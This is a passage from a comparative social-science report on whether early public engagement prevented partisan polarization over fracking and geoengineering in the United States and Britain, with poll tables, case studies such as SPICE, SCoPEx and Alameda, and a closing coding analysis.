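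Gas production in the Marcellus Shale, which lies under Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, grew nearly 13-fold between January 2007 and March 2015. The Obama administration did not announce the first nationwide safety rules for fracking until that March, and they applied only to federal and tribal land (Swift, 2015, *Americans Split on Support for Fracking in Oil, Natural Gas*). By then many landowners had signed leases, and more than 240 municipalities in the Marcellus region had banned fracking. A national consultation would have come after fracking was already widespread and its opponents had organized.

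### What Americans thought in 2012

The Yale Project on Climate Change Communication's *Fracking In the American Mind* (2012) reports on a survey of 1,061 American adults in August and September 2012. Of those surveyed, 54 percent had heard little or nothing about fracking and only 9 percent had heard a lot. Even after reading a short definition, 58 percent were undecided or didn't know whether they supported it, while 22 percent were in favour and 20 percent were against.

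Boudet, Clarke and colleagues (2014), in *"Fracking" controversy and communication*, used the same survey to find which traits went with support. Supporters tended to be older and politically conservative, to have a university degree and to watch television news more than once a week. They also tended to think of jobs or energy supplies when they heard the word "fracking". Women were more likely to be opposed, as were people with egalitarian values, people who knew more about fracking and those who thought first of environmental damage.

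About half of liberals and half of conservatives had not taken a side, but those who had were mostly split by ideology. Among conservatives, 37 percent supported fracking and 10 percent opposed it. Among liberals, 12 percent supported it and 39 percent opposed it.

Six months earlier, the Pew Research Center's *Those Aware of Fracking Favor Its Use* (2012) had already found a wide party gap. Pew asked for opinions only from people who had heard of fracking, which excluded 37 percent of Americans. Among those asked, 73 percent of Republicans and 33 percent of Democrats were in favour. Of all Republicans and all Democrats, the shares in favour were about 50 and 20 percent, still a gap of 30 points.

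American opinion on fracking had therefore polarized before it had fully formed. If officials had consulted the public in 2012, they would have found a great many people undecided and most of the others already in agreement with their party.

### The party gap since 2012

In the table, the figures for 2015 and 2016 come from Gallup and the rest from Pew. The Hill's *Poll* gives the 2014 results, and *How Americans feel about hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas* (Tyson and Kennedy, 2024) gives those for 2024. The newest results, from *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026), are about oil and gas drilling in general.

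| | Question | Republicans in favour (%) | Democrats in favour (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Fracking (only people who had heard of it) | 73 | 33 | 40 |
| November 2014 | Fracking | 62 | 29 | 33 |
| March 2015 | Fracking | 66 | 26 | 40 |
| March 2016 | Fracking | 55 | 25 | 30 |
| May 2024 | More fracking | 68 | 23 | 45 |
| March 2026 | Government should encourage oil and gas drilling | 62 | 18 | 44 |

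The gap was wide from the start and has not grown steadily. Small differences between rows mean little, because the pollsters worded their questions differently. But Gallup asked the same question in 2015 and 2016, and Republican support fell by 11 points. Oil was cheap at the time, and news outlets were reporting many earthquakes in Oklahoma and other drilling states. Republican support later recovered, from 56 percent in 2020 to 69 percent in Pew Research Center's *Americans' Views on Energy at the Start of Trump's Second Term* (2025).

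Some shifts in opinion have also had little to do with party. Pew Research Center (2013) found that opposition to more fracking rose from 38 to 49 percent between March and September 2013, with increases in most partisan groups. The AP-NORC Center's *Where Americans Stand On Energy & Climate* (2016) reported that many Americans still had no strong view, and that opponents outnumbered supporters two to one among those who did.

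Fewer people now lack an opinion on fracking. The share who told Gallup they had none fell from 19 percent in 2015 to 13 percent in 2016. In Pew's 2024 survey, 44 percent wanted more fracking, 53 percent didn't and 3 percent gave no answer, though Pew's online surveys usually don't offer "no opinion" as a choice.

Views on energy can still change. In 2020, 65 percent of Republicans thought the country should put wind and solar power ahead of fossil fuels. By March 2026, only 28 percent did. The 2026 survey took place during a war with Iran that had raised petrol prices, but most of the change had already happened by the spring of 2025. The parties are now further apart. Republicans also disagree among themselves about fracking. In 2024, 78 percent of those aged 65 and over wanted more of it, compared with 55 percent of those under 30.

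### What made it a party issue

In Pew's 2012 survey, the party gap on offshore oil and gas drilling was 39 points, almost the same as on fracking. Someone who knew almost nothing about shale could still answer based on a firm view of oil companies or environmentalists. Energy had only recently become so partisan. In April 2009 Republicans and Democrats hardly differed on whether the government should spend more on alternative energy research, but by March 2012 they were 29 points apart. Fracking became nationally known during those three years.

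Party leaders' positions explain less than one might expect. Republican politicians backed fracking fairly consistently, but prominent Democrats disagreed with each other. President Obama praised shale gas in his State of the Union in January 2012, but two months later Democrats who had heard of fracking opposed it by 52 to 33 percent. Governor Andrew Cuomo, also a Democrat, banned it in New York in December 2014. Bernie Sanders campaigned for a national ban in 2016. Kamala Harris supported a ban in 2019 but had dropped it by 2024, when she and Donald Trump were competing for Pennsylvania, the country's second-largest producer of natural gas.

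Democrats did not warm to fracking under Obama, which suggests that voters don't simply copy their party's most prominent leader. They may instead have taken their cues from environmental groups, which many of them trusted more on this subject. That fits the view that group signals shape opinion, but it also makes the view harder to test, because almost any pattern of opinion will match somebody's signal.

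The best-known signal was the film *Gasland* (2010), in which the director Josh Fox visits people who live near gas wells, some of whom set fire to their tap water. Officials in Colorado disputed the film's accuracy. HBO broadcast it in June 2010, and it received an Oscar nomination early the next year. Vasi and colleagues found that internet searches, Twitter messages and newspaper articles about fracking increased after each event. More than half of the newspaper articles that mentioned fracking in June 2010 also mentioned the film.

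Vasi and colleagues then looked for effects on local campaigns. They followed 3,322 cities in Pennsylvania, Ohio, New York and West Virginia day by day from July 2010 to May 2013. They used an activist website's calendar to record protests and other events against fracking. In the two months after a screening within five miles, the rate of these events was about 45 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Over four months, the increase was about 19 percent.

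Cities with more of these events were more likely to ban fracking. Once Vasi and colleagues accounted for the events, the direct link between screenings and bans was no longer statistically significant, so the film probably led to bans mainly by getting people to organize. But activists may have shown the film in towns that were ready to protest anyway. The effect over two months also appeared when the researchers compared similar cities with and without screenings. This makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

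Other things being equal, places that had voted more heavily for Obama in 2008 held fewer events against fracking, so these campaigns were not simply a Democratic cause. Vasi and colleagues suggest that many conservative landowners saw drilling as a threat to their property rights. Their study shows that a film could help start a campaign where official consultation had been missing, but it can't show that *Gasland* divided the parties, because it counted events and bans rather than opinions.

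The sociologist Allan Mazur, who studied how the controversy emerged between 2010 and 2012, also argues that *Gasland* played a large part, along with reporting in *The New York Times* and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of April 2010. He has long held that people worry more about a technology when they see a lot of news about it, even if the articles are balanced. That would help explain why opposition grew in both parties in 2013, but not why Republicans and Democrats started so far apart.

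### Did better-informed people agree more?

In the Yale survey, 80 percent of people who had heard nothing about fracking were undecided. Among those who had heard a lot, 43 percent supported it and 52 percent opposed it, so almost none were undecided.

Pew's figures from the same year show how this relates to politics. Conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats were the most likely to have heard of fracking, and among those who had, 75 percent of conservative Republicans and 26 percent of liberal Democrats were in favour. That is a gap of 49 points. Moderates in both parties had heard less, and the gap between them was only 28 points. (Pew interviewed just 89 moderate or liberal Republicans who had heard of fracking, so the second figure is rough.)

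Opinion on global warming shows the same pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove in either case that information polarised people. The evidence on education is also mixed. Boudet and colleagues found that people with degrees were more likely to support fracking, after adjusting for other traits. In Pew's survey, graduates were almost evenly split, while people with less education favoured fracking by nearly two to one. Pew's figures exclude people who had never heard of fracking and aren't adjusted for age, sex or politics, which may explain the difference.

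Christopher Clarke and colleagues reported in 2016, from another national survey, that ideology predicted support for fracking more strongly among Americans who lived further from the drilling. People near a well can also judge fracking by its local effects, such as lease payments or the state of their water.

### Britain: a fight before there was an industry

When fracking arrived in Britain, there was still time to engage the public early. In the spring of 2011, Cuadrilla fracked a well near Blackpool, in Lancashire, and set off two small earthquakes, the larger of magnitude 2.3. Work stopped, and the government's chief scientific adviser asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the technique. In June 2012 the two academies concluded that the country could manage the risks to health, safety and the environment, provided companies followed best practice and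 regulators enforced it.

The same two academies had held public workshops during their nanotechnology inquiry in 2004. Their review of fracking was technical, and they left the question of public acceptability to future research. Ministers allowed fracking to resume in December 2012. The following summer, protesters blockaded a drilling site at Balcombe in Sussex.

In January 2014 Prime Minister David Cameron announced that Britain was "going all out for shale" and offered local councils more of the tax revenue from drilling sites. The government also commissioned a public dialogue, which was largely about how to engage communities on shale. Although Britain did not yet have a shale industry, the dialogue came late in the public debate, after ministers had committed themselves and opponents had organized.

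Williams, Macnaghten and colleagues found in *Framing 'fracking'* that British institutions still relied heavily on the deficit model and treated technical safety as sufficient for good policy. Participants in their discussion groups in northern England were largely sceptical, and the official approach fitted poorly with their concerns.

In June 2015 Lancashire County Council refused Cuadrilla permission to frack at two new sites. The national government overruled the council on one of them, Preston New Road, in October 2016, and protesters gathered there for much of the next three years. Cuadrilla began fracking in October 2018. In August 2019 the fracking caused a magnitude 2.9 earthquake, and that November, shortly before a general election, the Conservative government imposed a moratorium in England. Liz Truss lifted it in September 2022, soon after becoming prime minister, against the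 wishes of some of her MPs. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored it the following month. Labour promised a permanent ban in its 2024 manifesto.

In the British government's tracking survey, support for fracking fell from 27 percent in December 2013 to 12 percent in March 2019, while opposition rose from 21 percent to 40 percent. Conservative voters were more favourable than Labour voters, but Conservative leaders changed position so often that loyal supporters had no consistent party line to follow. Nearly half the public still took no side in 2019.

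### The same conversation in four cities

In October 2014, researchers held one-day workshops on fracking in Los Angeles, Santa Barbara, London and Cardiff, none of which had shale drilling nearby. *Deliberating the perceived risks, benefits and societal implications of shale gas* (Thomas, Partridge and colleagues, 2017) reports on the 55 people who took part. Recruiters told them only that the day would be about technology and society. The participants discussed posters listing six advantages and six disadvantages, compared statements from industry, scientists and campaigners, and played city councillors choosing between energy projects. A panel of five experts had reviewed the material. The organizers mostly said "shale gas and oil extraction" because "fracking" has negative associations.

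Most participants arrived neutral or undecided about fracking. By the end of the day, 22 felt bad or very bad about it and only two felt good. In all four cities, more people thought the risks outweighed the benefits than thought the opposite. Many of those who still felt neither good nor bad saw both large benefits and large risks and didn't want to trade one for the other.

The two countries have different mineral ownership laws and drilling histories, yet people raised much the same points. They liked the idea of depending less on foreign energy, but they worried most about water. "If your water quality is ruined, you actually can't live here," said a woman in Santa Barbara. They doubted the promised jobs and lower bills would come, and they expected companies and governments to collect the benefits while other people lived with the damage. They wanted firm facts but distrusted the officials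 and companies who would supply them. Many would have preferred to spend the money on renewable energy.

Several of these views may help explain why British policy ran into trouble. Participants often saw payments to local communities as bribes, and Cameron had offered councils extra tax revenue nine months earlier. A man in London objected that central government could veto local decisions, and two years later ministers did so in Lancashire. Participants in both countries also thought that fracking should not go ahead if it caused even small earthquakes.

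Local experience explains some of the differences. In Los Angeles, people worried most about earthquakes, but some had grown up among oil pumps and thought a few more wells would hardly matter. People in Cardiff compared shale with coal mining, which some remembered as part of their heritage. Some Americans wanted more consistent federal rules, whereas people in Britain wanted more local control.

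Fifty-five people can't represent two countries, and Thomas and colleagues warn against applying the results to places where companies already drill. The workshops also had no comparison group, so reading the posters alone might have had the same effect as discussing them. But the participants became warier as they learned more, even though none of them had a lease or a well next door. The recruited groups in Britain's debate on GM crops had also become warier as they learned more. Early dialogue may therefore not produce the support that a company or minister hopes for.

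## Geoengineering: early dialogue, then political bans

Geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, takes two main forms. Some methods remove carbon dioxide from the air, for example by planting forests or running air through chemical filters. Others reflect a little sunlight back into space. Most of the controversy is about this second form, which researchers call solar geoengineering or solar radiation management.

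The best-known proposal is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanoes do. Hester and Segall (2026) note in *The Case Against Blanket Bans* that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo lowered global temperatures by about 0.5°C for two years. Another proposal is to brighten low clouds over the sea by spraying salt into them. Neither method would remove carbon dioxide or stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. If people sprayed the stratosphere for many years and then stopped abruptly, the world would warm very fast.

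Yet the physicist David Keith estimated that a stratospheric programme might cost only about $1 billion a year (quoted in Skuce, 2015, *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*). At that price, a single country could change the climate for everyone. Removing carbon dioxide costs much more, but its risks are mostly local.

### Early dialogue in Britain

British scientists and officials began discussing solar geoengineering with the public while it existed mainly in computer models. In a 2009 report, the Royal Society judged stratospheric particles the fastest, cheapest and most effective option, though potentially more dangerous than removing carbon dioxide. It also recommended public engagement. Academics then drew up the Oxford Principles, general rules on public engagement, openness, risk assessment and governance. Kwa and Van Hemert (2011), in *Engineering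 the Planet*, argue that such principles can't deal adequately with projects already under way.

In early 2010 the Natural Environment Research Council, which funds British environmental science, ran *Experiment Earth?*, the first major series of public events on geoengineering in Britain. The council wanted to know what people thought about future research. About 85 people met in Birmingham, Cardiff and Cornwall to learn about the methods and question scientists. They generally preferred removing carbon dioxide to reflecting sunlight, and particularly liked methods that seemed natural, such as planting trees. Most accepted further research as long as it didn't replace cuts in emissions.

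Hardly any participants knew what geoengineering was when they arrived, so these preferences may depend heavily on how the organizers described each method. For example, comparing sprayed particles to a volcano makes the method sound more natural than mentioning sulphuric acid does.

### The balloon that never flew

The next project, Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), was one of the first large research projects on reflecting sunlight and the first to propose an outdoor experiment. Three people who worked on it, a social scientist and two researchers, describe it in *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013).

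The team wanted to see how a balloon on a long tether would behave in the wind, because a much larger one might someday hold up a hose carrying particles to the stratosphere. The test balloon would have floated about a kilometre up and sprayed a little water. Campaign groups and journalists took notice long before any launch. The funders, who had appointed an outside panel to review the plan, postponed the test while the team found out what people thought of it.

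Stilgoe and colleagues describe 29 interviews, with 12 people from environmental and humanitarian groups, 11 scientists and six others. Fifteen people also attended a workshop. The organizers looked for constructive critics rather than a representative sample of the public.

Almost everyone agreed that the test itself posed no direct environmental risk but deserved more debate. One participant said, "The purpose was the problem." Several thought that research would lead to use without anyone deciding that it should. A patent application for the balloon technology, filed before the project began, added to the concern. It listed two SPICE researchers as inventors, though they didn't own the rights. Some participants thought the application tied the balloon explicitly to geoengineering.

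In May 2012 the team cancelled the test, citing gaps in governance and the uncertainty over intellectual property. Other researchers had asked groups of ordinary British people about the same experiment. Most participants were willing to let it go ahead, although few were comfortable with ever using the technique.

SPICE had unusually large consequences for an engagement exercise. Scientists heard objections early and dropped their plan. Someone who thinks the world needs this research could also say that they gave up a harmless experiment because of worries about a different, hypothetical one.

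Some scientists have proposed avoiding such disputes by exempting experiments too small to affect the environment from special scrutiny. Stilgoe and colleagues think that would fail, because people objected to SPICE for reasons unrelated to its size. They also mention E-PEACE, an American project that carried out an outdoor experiment on cloud formation at about the same time. It was clearly relevant to geoengineering but wasn't labelled as such, and it escaped some of the attention SPICE received. Other scientists could easily conclude from this that it is safer to say less.

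### Could geoengineering ease the climate dispute?

Kahan's research group wondered whether hearing about geoengineering might make people less divided over climate science. Kahan thinks people take in scientific information through two channels, one for the facts and one for what believing them would mean to their social group. News about climate change usually comes with demands for limits on industry, which offend people who admire industry. News about geoengineering presents technology as a solution, so it might offend them less.

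*Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015) tested this on about 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England. Each person first read one of three invented newspaper stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on carbon dioxide. In another, the same scientists called for research on geoengineering instead of stricter limits. The third, for comparison, was about who should pay for traffic lights.

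Everyone then read the same article, which was from an invented journal but based on real research. It reported that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought. The participants rated how valid the research seemed and how serious a risk climate change was.

As in Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, the researchers compared hierarchical individualists with egalitarian communitarians. The two groups disagreed less about the article after the geoengineering story than after the story about stricter limits. Hierarchical individualists found the research more credible, by 0.17 standard deviations, and egalitarian communitarians found it less credible, by 0.20.

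The comparison with the traffic-light story is less impressive. Regression results in an earlier draft, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, imply a gap between the two outlooks of roughly 1.7 standard deviations after the story about stricter limits, 1.4 after the traffic-light story and 1.2 after the geoengineering story. Kahan and colleagues call the last two comparable. So it may be more accurate to say that the story about stricter limits drove people apart than that the geoengineering story brought them together.

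In the experiment, readers of the geoengineering story were also slightly more concerned about climate change than readers of the traffic-light story, by 0.13 standard deviations. This contradicts the common worry that people who hear about a technical fix will stop caring about the problem.

Skuce objects that the geoengineering story was a fantasy in which the technology was sure to work and would spare consumers and businesses the heavy cost of cutting emissions. Skuce suspects that hierarchical individualists would have been less keen if they had read that real geoengineering might need new taxes, international control and trust in climate models. This is a fair objection to using the result as a guide to honest communication, but an untrue story can still test whether people react to what it means for their group.

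A bigger problem was the experiment's assumption that geoengineering would appeal to people on the right because it celebrates human ingenuity. In the United States, the politicians who tried to ban geoengineering a decade later came mostly from the right.

### Harvard's advisory committee

There had been much less public dialogue in the United States. In *Swimming upstream*, Carr, Yung and Preston (2014) urged scientists to engage Americans early and warned that doing it properly would take more effort than many expected. In 2017 a network of institutions announced a project to involve citizens in deciding how to govern the research (ECAST's *Engaging Citizens to Inform Governance of Geoengineering Research*). But by then the best-known American experiment had been in preparation for years.

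At Harvard, David Keith and the chemist Frank Keutsch planned to release a small plume of particles from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how the plume behaved. They called the project the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. Harvard set up an outside advisory committee in 2019, according to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*. The committee had to invent its own procedures and decided to review the project's finances, science, legality and engagement with society.

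The team wanted to test the balloon's equipment near Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in June 2021. The *SCoPEx Proposed Platform Launch Announcement* said the flight would release no particles and would need the committee's approval. Kiruna is in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people. The Saami Council found out about the plan and wrote to the committee, the Swedish government and the company that would launch the balloon. It objected to developing technology to manipulate the atmosphere at all, much as SPICE's critics had. The committee advised Harvard to postpone the flight until the team had talked with people in Sweden.

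That conversation never took place. The researchers suspended their work in 2023, and Keutsch abandoned the experiment in March 2024. Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for a time, explains what went wrong in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*. The committee started several years into the project, too late to influence the early choices, and outsiders accused Harvard of creating it to justify the experiment. The committee and the scientists also couldn't agree on which of them should organize the engagement.

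Bedsworth was alarmed by the lesson one of the lead scientists took from Sweden: "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". The scientist concluded that openness had been the mistake, whereas supporters of engagement want scientists to conclude that they should have engaged the public sooner.

### Alameda finds out from the newspapers

In the spring of 2024, University of Washington researchers sprayed sea salt from the deck of the *USS Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. They were testing a machine that might later be used to brighten clouds. The organizers kept the details "tightly held" because they feared that critics would try to stop them, according to a press report on the website of CICOES, a research institute at the university.

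The city owned the pier, but its officials learned about the experiment late. CBS News' *Alameda nixes climate geoengineering experiment* reports that the city halted it in May, after press coverage. In June, all five city council members voted not to let it resume. The City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024) lists their concerns. Nobody had notified the city or the public, the researchers hadn't contacted the regional air and water regulators, and the council wanted more analysis of possible health effects on people nearby, especially young people.

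Consultants to the city had found no measurable health risk. As with SPICE, a small and apparently harmless test was stopped for other reasons, but Alameda's complaints were more practical. The council objected to not being informed, which didn't require it to take a position on whether anyone should ever cool the planet.

The following year, *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show* (Hiar, 2025) used hundreds of documents to show that the team had been planning a far larger test, over 3,900 square miles of ocean. In August 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency told the public that the Alameda experiment may have been the first step towards a larger, undisclosed one (EPA, 2025). This gave people who already believed that scientists were secretly interfering with the sky their best evidence yet.

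### Chemtrails

Aircraft leave white trails because water vapour in their exhaust freezes into ice crystals. Since the 1990s, some people have believed that governments or hidden organizations are using these "chemtrails" to spray chemicals on the population. There is no evidence for this, but about 10 percent of Americans believe it, according to Hester and Segall.

Many more people find the chemtrails theory plausible. Dustin Tingley and Gernot Wagner analysed a 2016 survey of 1,000 Americans in *Solar geoengineering and the chemtrails conspiracy on social media* (2017). About 10 percent called the theory completely true and another 20 to 30 percent called it somewhat true, with no apparent difference between the parties. They also found that conspiracy theories made up most of the social media discussion of geoengineering.

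Few people knew much about the real proposals. *Public understanding of solar radiation management* (2011), by Ashley Mercer, David Keith and Jacqueline Sharp, reported on a survey of 3,105 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Only 8 percent could correctly define "geoengineering", though 45 percent could define "climate engineering", a term whose meaning is easier to guess. Most respondents supported research. The strongest opponents tended to be conservatives who distrusted governments and other elites and doubted that there was a climate problem.

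Skuce cites another poll, which similarly found that people who thought the world wasn't warming overwhelmingly expected adding materials to the atmosphere to do more harm than good. One of the pollsters was surprised at how few respondents chose "not sure". Because the subject was so unfamiliar, many of the other answers probably expressed a general feeling about tampering with nature or trusting scientists.

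These surveys count against a simple version of the signals view, because conservative opponents were already the most determined group around 2010, before any prominent politician had campaigned on the subject. But the parties' supporters didn't differ noticeably over chemtrails in 2016, so distrust on the right hadn't yet become a party position.

Reactions vary widely between countries. In 2024, Chad Baum, Livia Fritz and colleagues published a survey of more than 30,000 people in 30 countries. People in poorer countries, which climate change will probably hurt most, were more favourable towards geoengineering than people in richer ones.

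### From Tennessee to 38 states

Tennessee passed the first state ban in April 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in June 2025, according to E&E News' *Iowa considers criminalizing cloud seeding, geoengineering*. Xataka On's *States Are Moving to Ban Weather Modification, Enshrining Conspiracy Into Law* quotes the Tennessee text as asserting that the federal government may be conducting experiments by "intentionally dispersing chemicals into the atmosphere". In 2026 Louisiana's legislature passed an amendment, *Senate Bill No. 189*, that mentions "the burning of fuel in an aircraft engine" as a way of releasing such substances.

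Florida's law is the harshest. Breaking it is a felony with a fine of up to $100,000. Public airports must report monthly on aircraft that might carry equipment for changing the weather, and residents can report suspicious activity in the sky on a state website. Hester and Segall found no documented violations. The state's environment department told PolitiFact that it had received no applications to modify the weather since licensing began in 1957, although citrus growers had tried cloud seeding that year.

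Hester and Segall, who want permits instead of bans, counted 133 bills in 38 states between 2023 and mid-2026. Their count includes bills against weather modification such as cloud seeding (releasing particles into clouds to produce rain or prevent hail). SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* (2026) counts only proposed bans on solar geoengineering, which it had found in 37 states and at the federal level by 27 July 2026. Most of the bills failed, and both sources put the number of state bans in force at three.

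Hester and Segall say that anti-vaccination organizations coordinated many of the state campaigns. After COVID-19, these groups already had members, donors and a distrust of official scientists, so they could take up a new subject quickly. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. praised the state bans in March 2025, and that July the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene introduced a bill to make weather modification a federal crime.

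Each disaster brings the issue more attention. Florida's attorney general blamed cloud seeding for the deadly Texas floods of 2025, a claim meteorologists refuted within hours. The law professor Edward Parson told Free Malaysia Today (*Proposed 'weather control' bans surge across US states*, 2025) that bills to ban weather control often "prohibit something that is not happening", and worried that the number of bills would make people think the threat was real.

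The parties are still not cleanly divided. Progressive legislators have generally not sponsored or supported the bans, but Iowa's bill passed its first subcommittee with votes from both parties. Several Republican states, including Utah, Idaho and Texas, run or allow cloud seeding because their farmers need the water. Hiar (2026), in *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification*, describes The GeoFight, a campaign that uses lawsuits, donations and social media to shape the debate. If it succeeds, Republicans may turn against cloud seeding, which their own states have used for decades.

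Surprising the public with a test can lead to permit rules instead of a ban. In the summer of 2026, a company called Rainmaker angered people in Homer, Alaska, by testing cloud seeding there without the knowledge of local officials or residents. In October the local government, the Kenai Peninsula Borough, passed a law that requires anyone who wants to modify the weather or climate to disclose their plans and get a permit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the world. Craig Segall wrote both that article and the paper on permits, so he has an interest in presenting Alaska as a model. Still, residents asked for openness and control over future tests, and their representatives provided both.

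### British research since 2025

Britain returned to outdoor experiments in May 2025, 13 years after SPICE. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds risky research, announced about £57 million for 21 projects on cooling the climate. Five included small outdoor experiments, such as thickening Arctic sea ice by pumping seawater onto it. The government said it had no plans to use solar geoengineering.

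The agency's rules address many of the earlier complaints. Before an outdoor experiment can start, the team must publish an assessment of its environmental effects and consult people who live nearby, which would have ruled out the secrecy in Alameda. The experiments must be small and short, and an independent committee oversees the programme.

But the agency had chosen the projects before the local consultations began. Residents can influence whether and how a nearby experiment takes place, but they can't easily reopen the decision to study the technology. SPICE's critics had objected to that decision.

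Britain also has people who believe in chemtrails. In 2025 a petition to make geoengineering illegal collected more than 100,000 signatures, enough to get a debate in parliament. But no major British party took up the cause, and no ban followed.

### Whom did the early dialogue reach?

The British exercises involved a few hundred people at most. The organizers of the SPICE interviews chose critics who would be constructive, which made sense for improving an experiment but excluded anyone who thinks the government is already poisoning the air. The Saami Council joined the discussion of SCoPEx without being invited. In Alameda there was no discussion until the press forced one. The American bans therefore don't show that early public engagement failed, since the Americans who later campaigned for them had almost no chance to take part in any.

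Dialogue might not have won over chemtrail believers. People were talking about chemtrails a decade before the Royal Society published its report, so the belief had already formed by the time of the British dialogues, even though these came early in the research. Believers could also have taken an invitation to discuss spraying the stratosphere as an admission that it was already happening. Better engagement would probably have helped most in places like Alameda and Homer, where residents had ordinary complaints about notice and safety that organizers could have addressed.

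Britain is a fairer test of public dialogue than the United States, because its scientists started it early and its funders changed course after listening. British politics on geoengineering has stayed much calmer. But leading British politicians have said very little about it, so either early dialogue or the lack of a party fight could explain the calm.

That may not last. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) argues that governments and companies increasingly seem to pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage, while the rules lag behind. In *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, Hiar (2026) reports that two former insiders believe policymakers in the United States and the European Union are considering the technology but aren't yet willing to say so publicly. If the insiders are right, those policymakers are repeating the mistake made in Alameda on a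 much larger scale.

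## Did timing predict polarization in the four cases?

Public opinion split clearly by party in only one of nine national cases, fracking in the United States. The country held no national dialogue on fracking before drilling spread, so the upstream view can explain the split. But Americans had no early dialogue on GM food either, and Republicans and Democrats hold much the same views of it.

The table gives each case's step on the timing scale: 1 is before products exist, 2 is before wide use, 3 is after wide use, and 4 is after organized opposition. Where experts held several exercises, the table uses the step at which they held the largest one. Where they held none, it uses the step the technology had reached when it became a national issue. A party split means a gap of about 20 points or more between the parties in the public's answers, regardless of what politicians were doing.

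| Case | Step | Who engaged the public | People reached | Hardened? | Split by party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM food, Britain | 4 | A government-backed debate, 2003 | About 20,000 at meetings | No | No sign |
| GM food, US | 3 | No national exercise | Very few | Partly | No |
| Nanotechnology, Britain | 2 | Academies, campaigners and a research council, 2004–2008 | Probably hundreds | No | No sign |
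| Nanotechnology, US | 2 | Universities and federal programmes, from 2003 | Small groups | No | No |
| Nanotechnology, France | 2 | A national commission, 2009–2010 | Unclear, as protesters disrupted many meetings | No sign | No sign |
| Fracking, US | 3 | No national exercise | Very few | Partly | Yes, by 30 to 45 points |
| Fracking, Britain | 4 | A government dialogue, 2014 | Small groups | No | Weakly |
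| Geoengineering, Britain | 1 | Research funders and scientists, 2010–2012 | A few hundred at most | No | No sign |
| Geoengineering, US | 4 | Almost nobody before the first state bans | Very few | Only a minority | Legislators mostly, the public unclear |

"No sign" is a weaker claim than "No". It means that the parties did not fight over the technology, not that a poll found their supporters in agreement.

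The column on hardening is the least certain, because researchers rarely questioned the same people twice. British opinion on GM food counts as open because half the public took no side just after the 2003 debate. American opinion on GM food counts as partly hardened because nearly half of adults endorsed an absolute ban, though critics doubt they meant it. On fracking, the share of Americans without a view shrank, but Republican support still fell by 11 points in one year.

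### Early or late, split or not

Experts engaged the public early in four cases, and opinion didn't split by party in any of them. In the five cases where they engaged late or not at all, opinion split clearly in one, split weakly in another, may be splitting now in a third and didn't split in the other two. That looks like modest support for the upstream view.

Timing is a weaker predictor of polarization than it looks. If only the clear split counts, predicting a split wherever engagement came late and no split wherever it came early is right in five cases out of nine. Predicting a split wherever the parties took opposing sides is right in seven, but always predicting no split is right in eight. If British fracking and American geoengineering also count as splits, the scores become seven for timing, nine for party conflict and six for always predicting no split.

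Either way, party conflict predicts polarization better than timing does, but the comparison is biased in its favor. Anyone who codes the cases today already knows where opinion split and may look harder for party conflict in those cases.

### Comparing cases that have something in common

Late engagement can't explain why Americans split by party over fracking but not over GM food, because public discussion came late for both. Pew Research Center's *Americans, Politics and Science Issues* (2015) reports on an August 2014 survey of 2,002 adults. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to favour fracking, but the parties didn't differ on whether GM food is safe to eat. 41 percent of liberals, 36 percent of moderates and 37 percent of conservatives thought it was.

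Americans did disagree about GM food, but not along political lines. Men were more likely than women to call it safe, as were people with more education or more knowledge of science. In a later survey, Pew found attitudes to food issues "conspicuously not political", according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Politics, demographics don't explain GMO attitudes, say Pew*.

The comparison of GM food in Europe and the United States weakens the case for early engagement. Europeans had more dialogue than Americans and had it sooner, starting with the Danish panel of 1987 and the British one of 1994. Yet Europe had boycotts, wrecked field trials and a moratorium on GM food, while Americans largely accepted it. Dialogue probably didn't cause the opposition, since the Danish and British governments both acted when people were already arguing. Mad cow disease and the unlabelled soya are better explanations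 for the difference, but the early panels still didn't head off the controversy.

The British and American governments were both slow to consult the public on fracking, but the party gap was much wider in the United States. This comparison favours the signals view, because British Conservatives got a less consistent message from their leaders than American Republicans did. But the countries also differed in other ways, such as American landowners being able to earn money from a well when British residents mostly couldn't.

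Geoengineering is the best comparison for supporters of early engagement, since Britain had early dialogue and stayed calm, while three American states without it passed bans. But the signals view predicts the same result, because political parties in Britain did not fight over the issue.

### If another coder disagreed

Several entries in the table could reasonably be different, and some of the changes would matter.

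| Case | Other possible coding | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| GM food, Britain | Early, because a lay panel questioned experts in 1994 | An early exercise would have preceded a mass controversy, though not a party split. |
| Fracking, Britain | Early, because companies had drilled very little | Earlier consultation would go with a weaker party gap, which favours the upstream view. |
| Geoengineering, US | Early, because research had barely left the laboratory and a project to involve citizens began in 2017 | If voters follow their legislators, this would be the first early case to split. |
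| Nanotechnology, all three countries | Untested, because few people had an opinion | British geoengineering would be the only early case left, and few people have a view on that either. |

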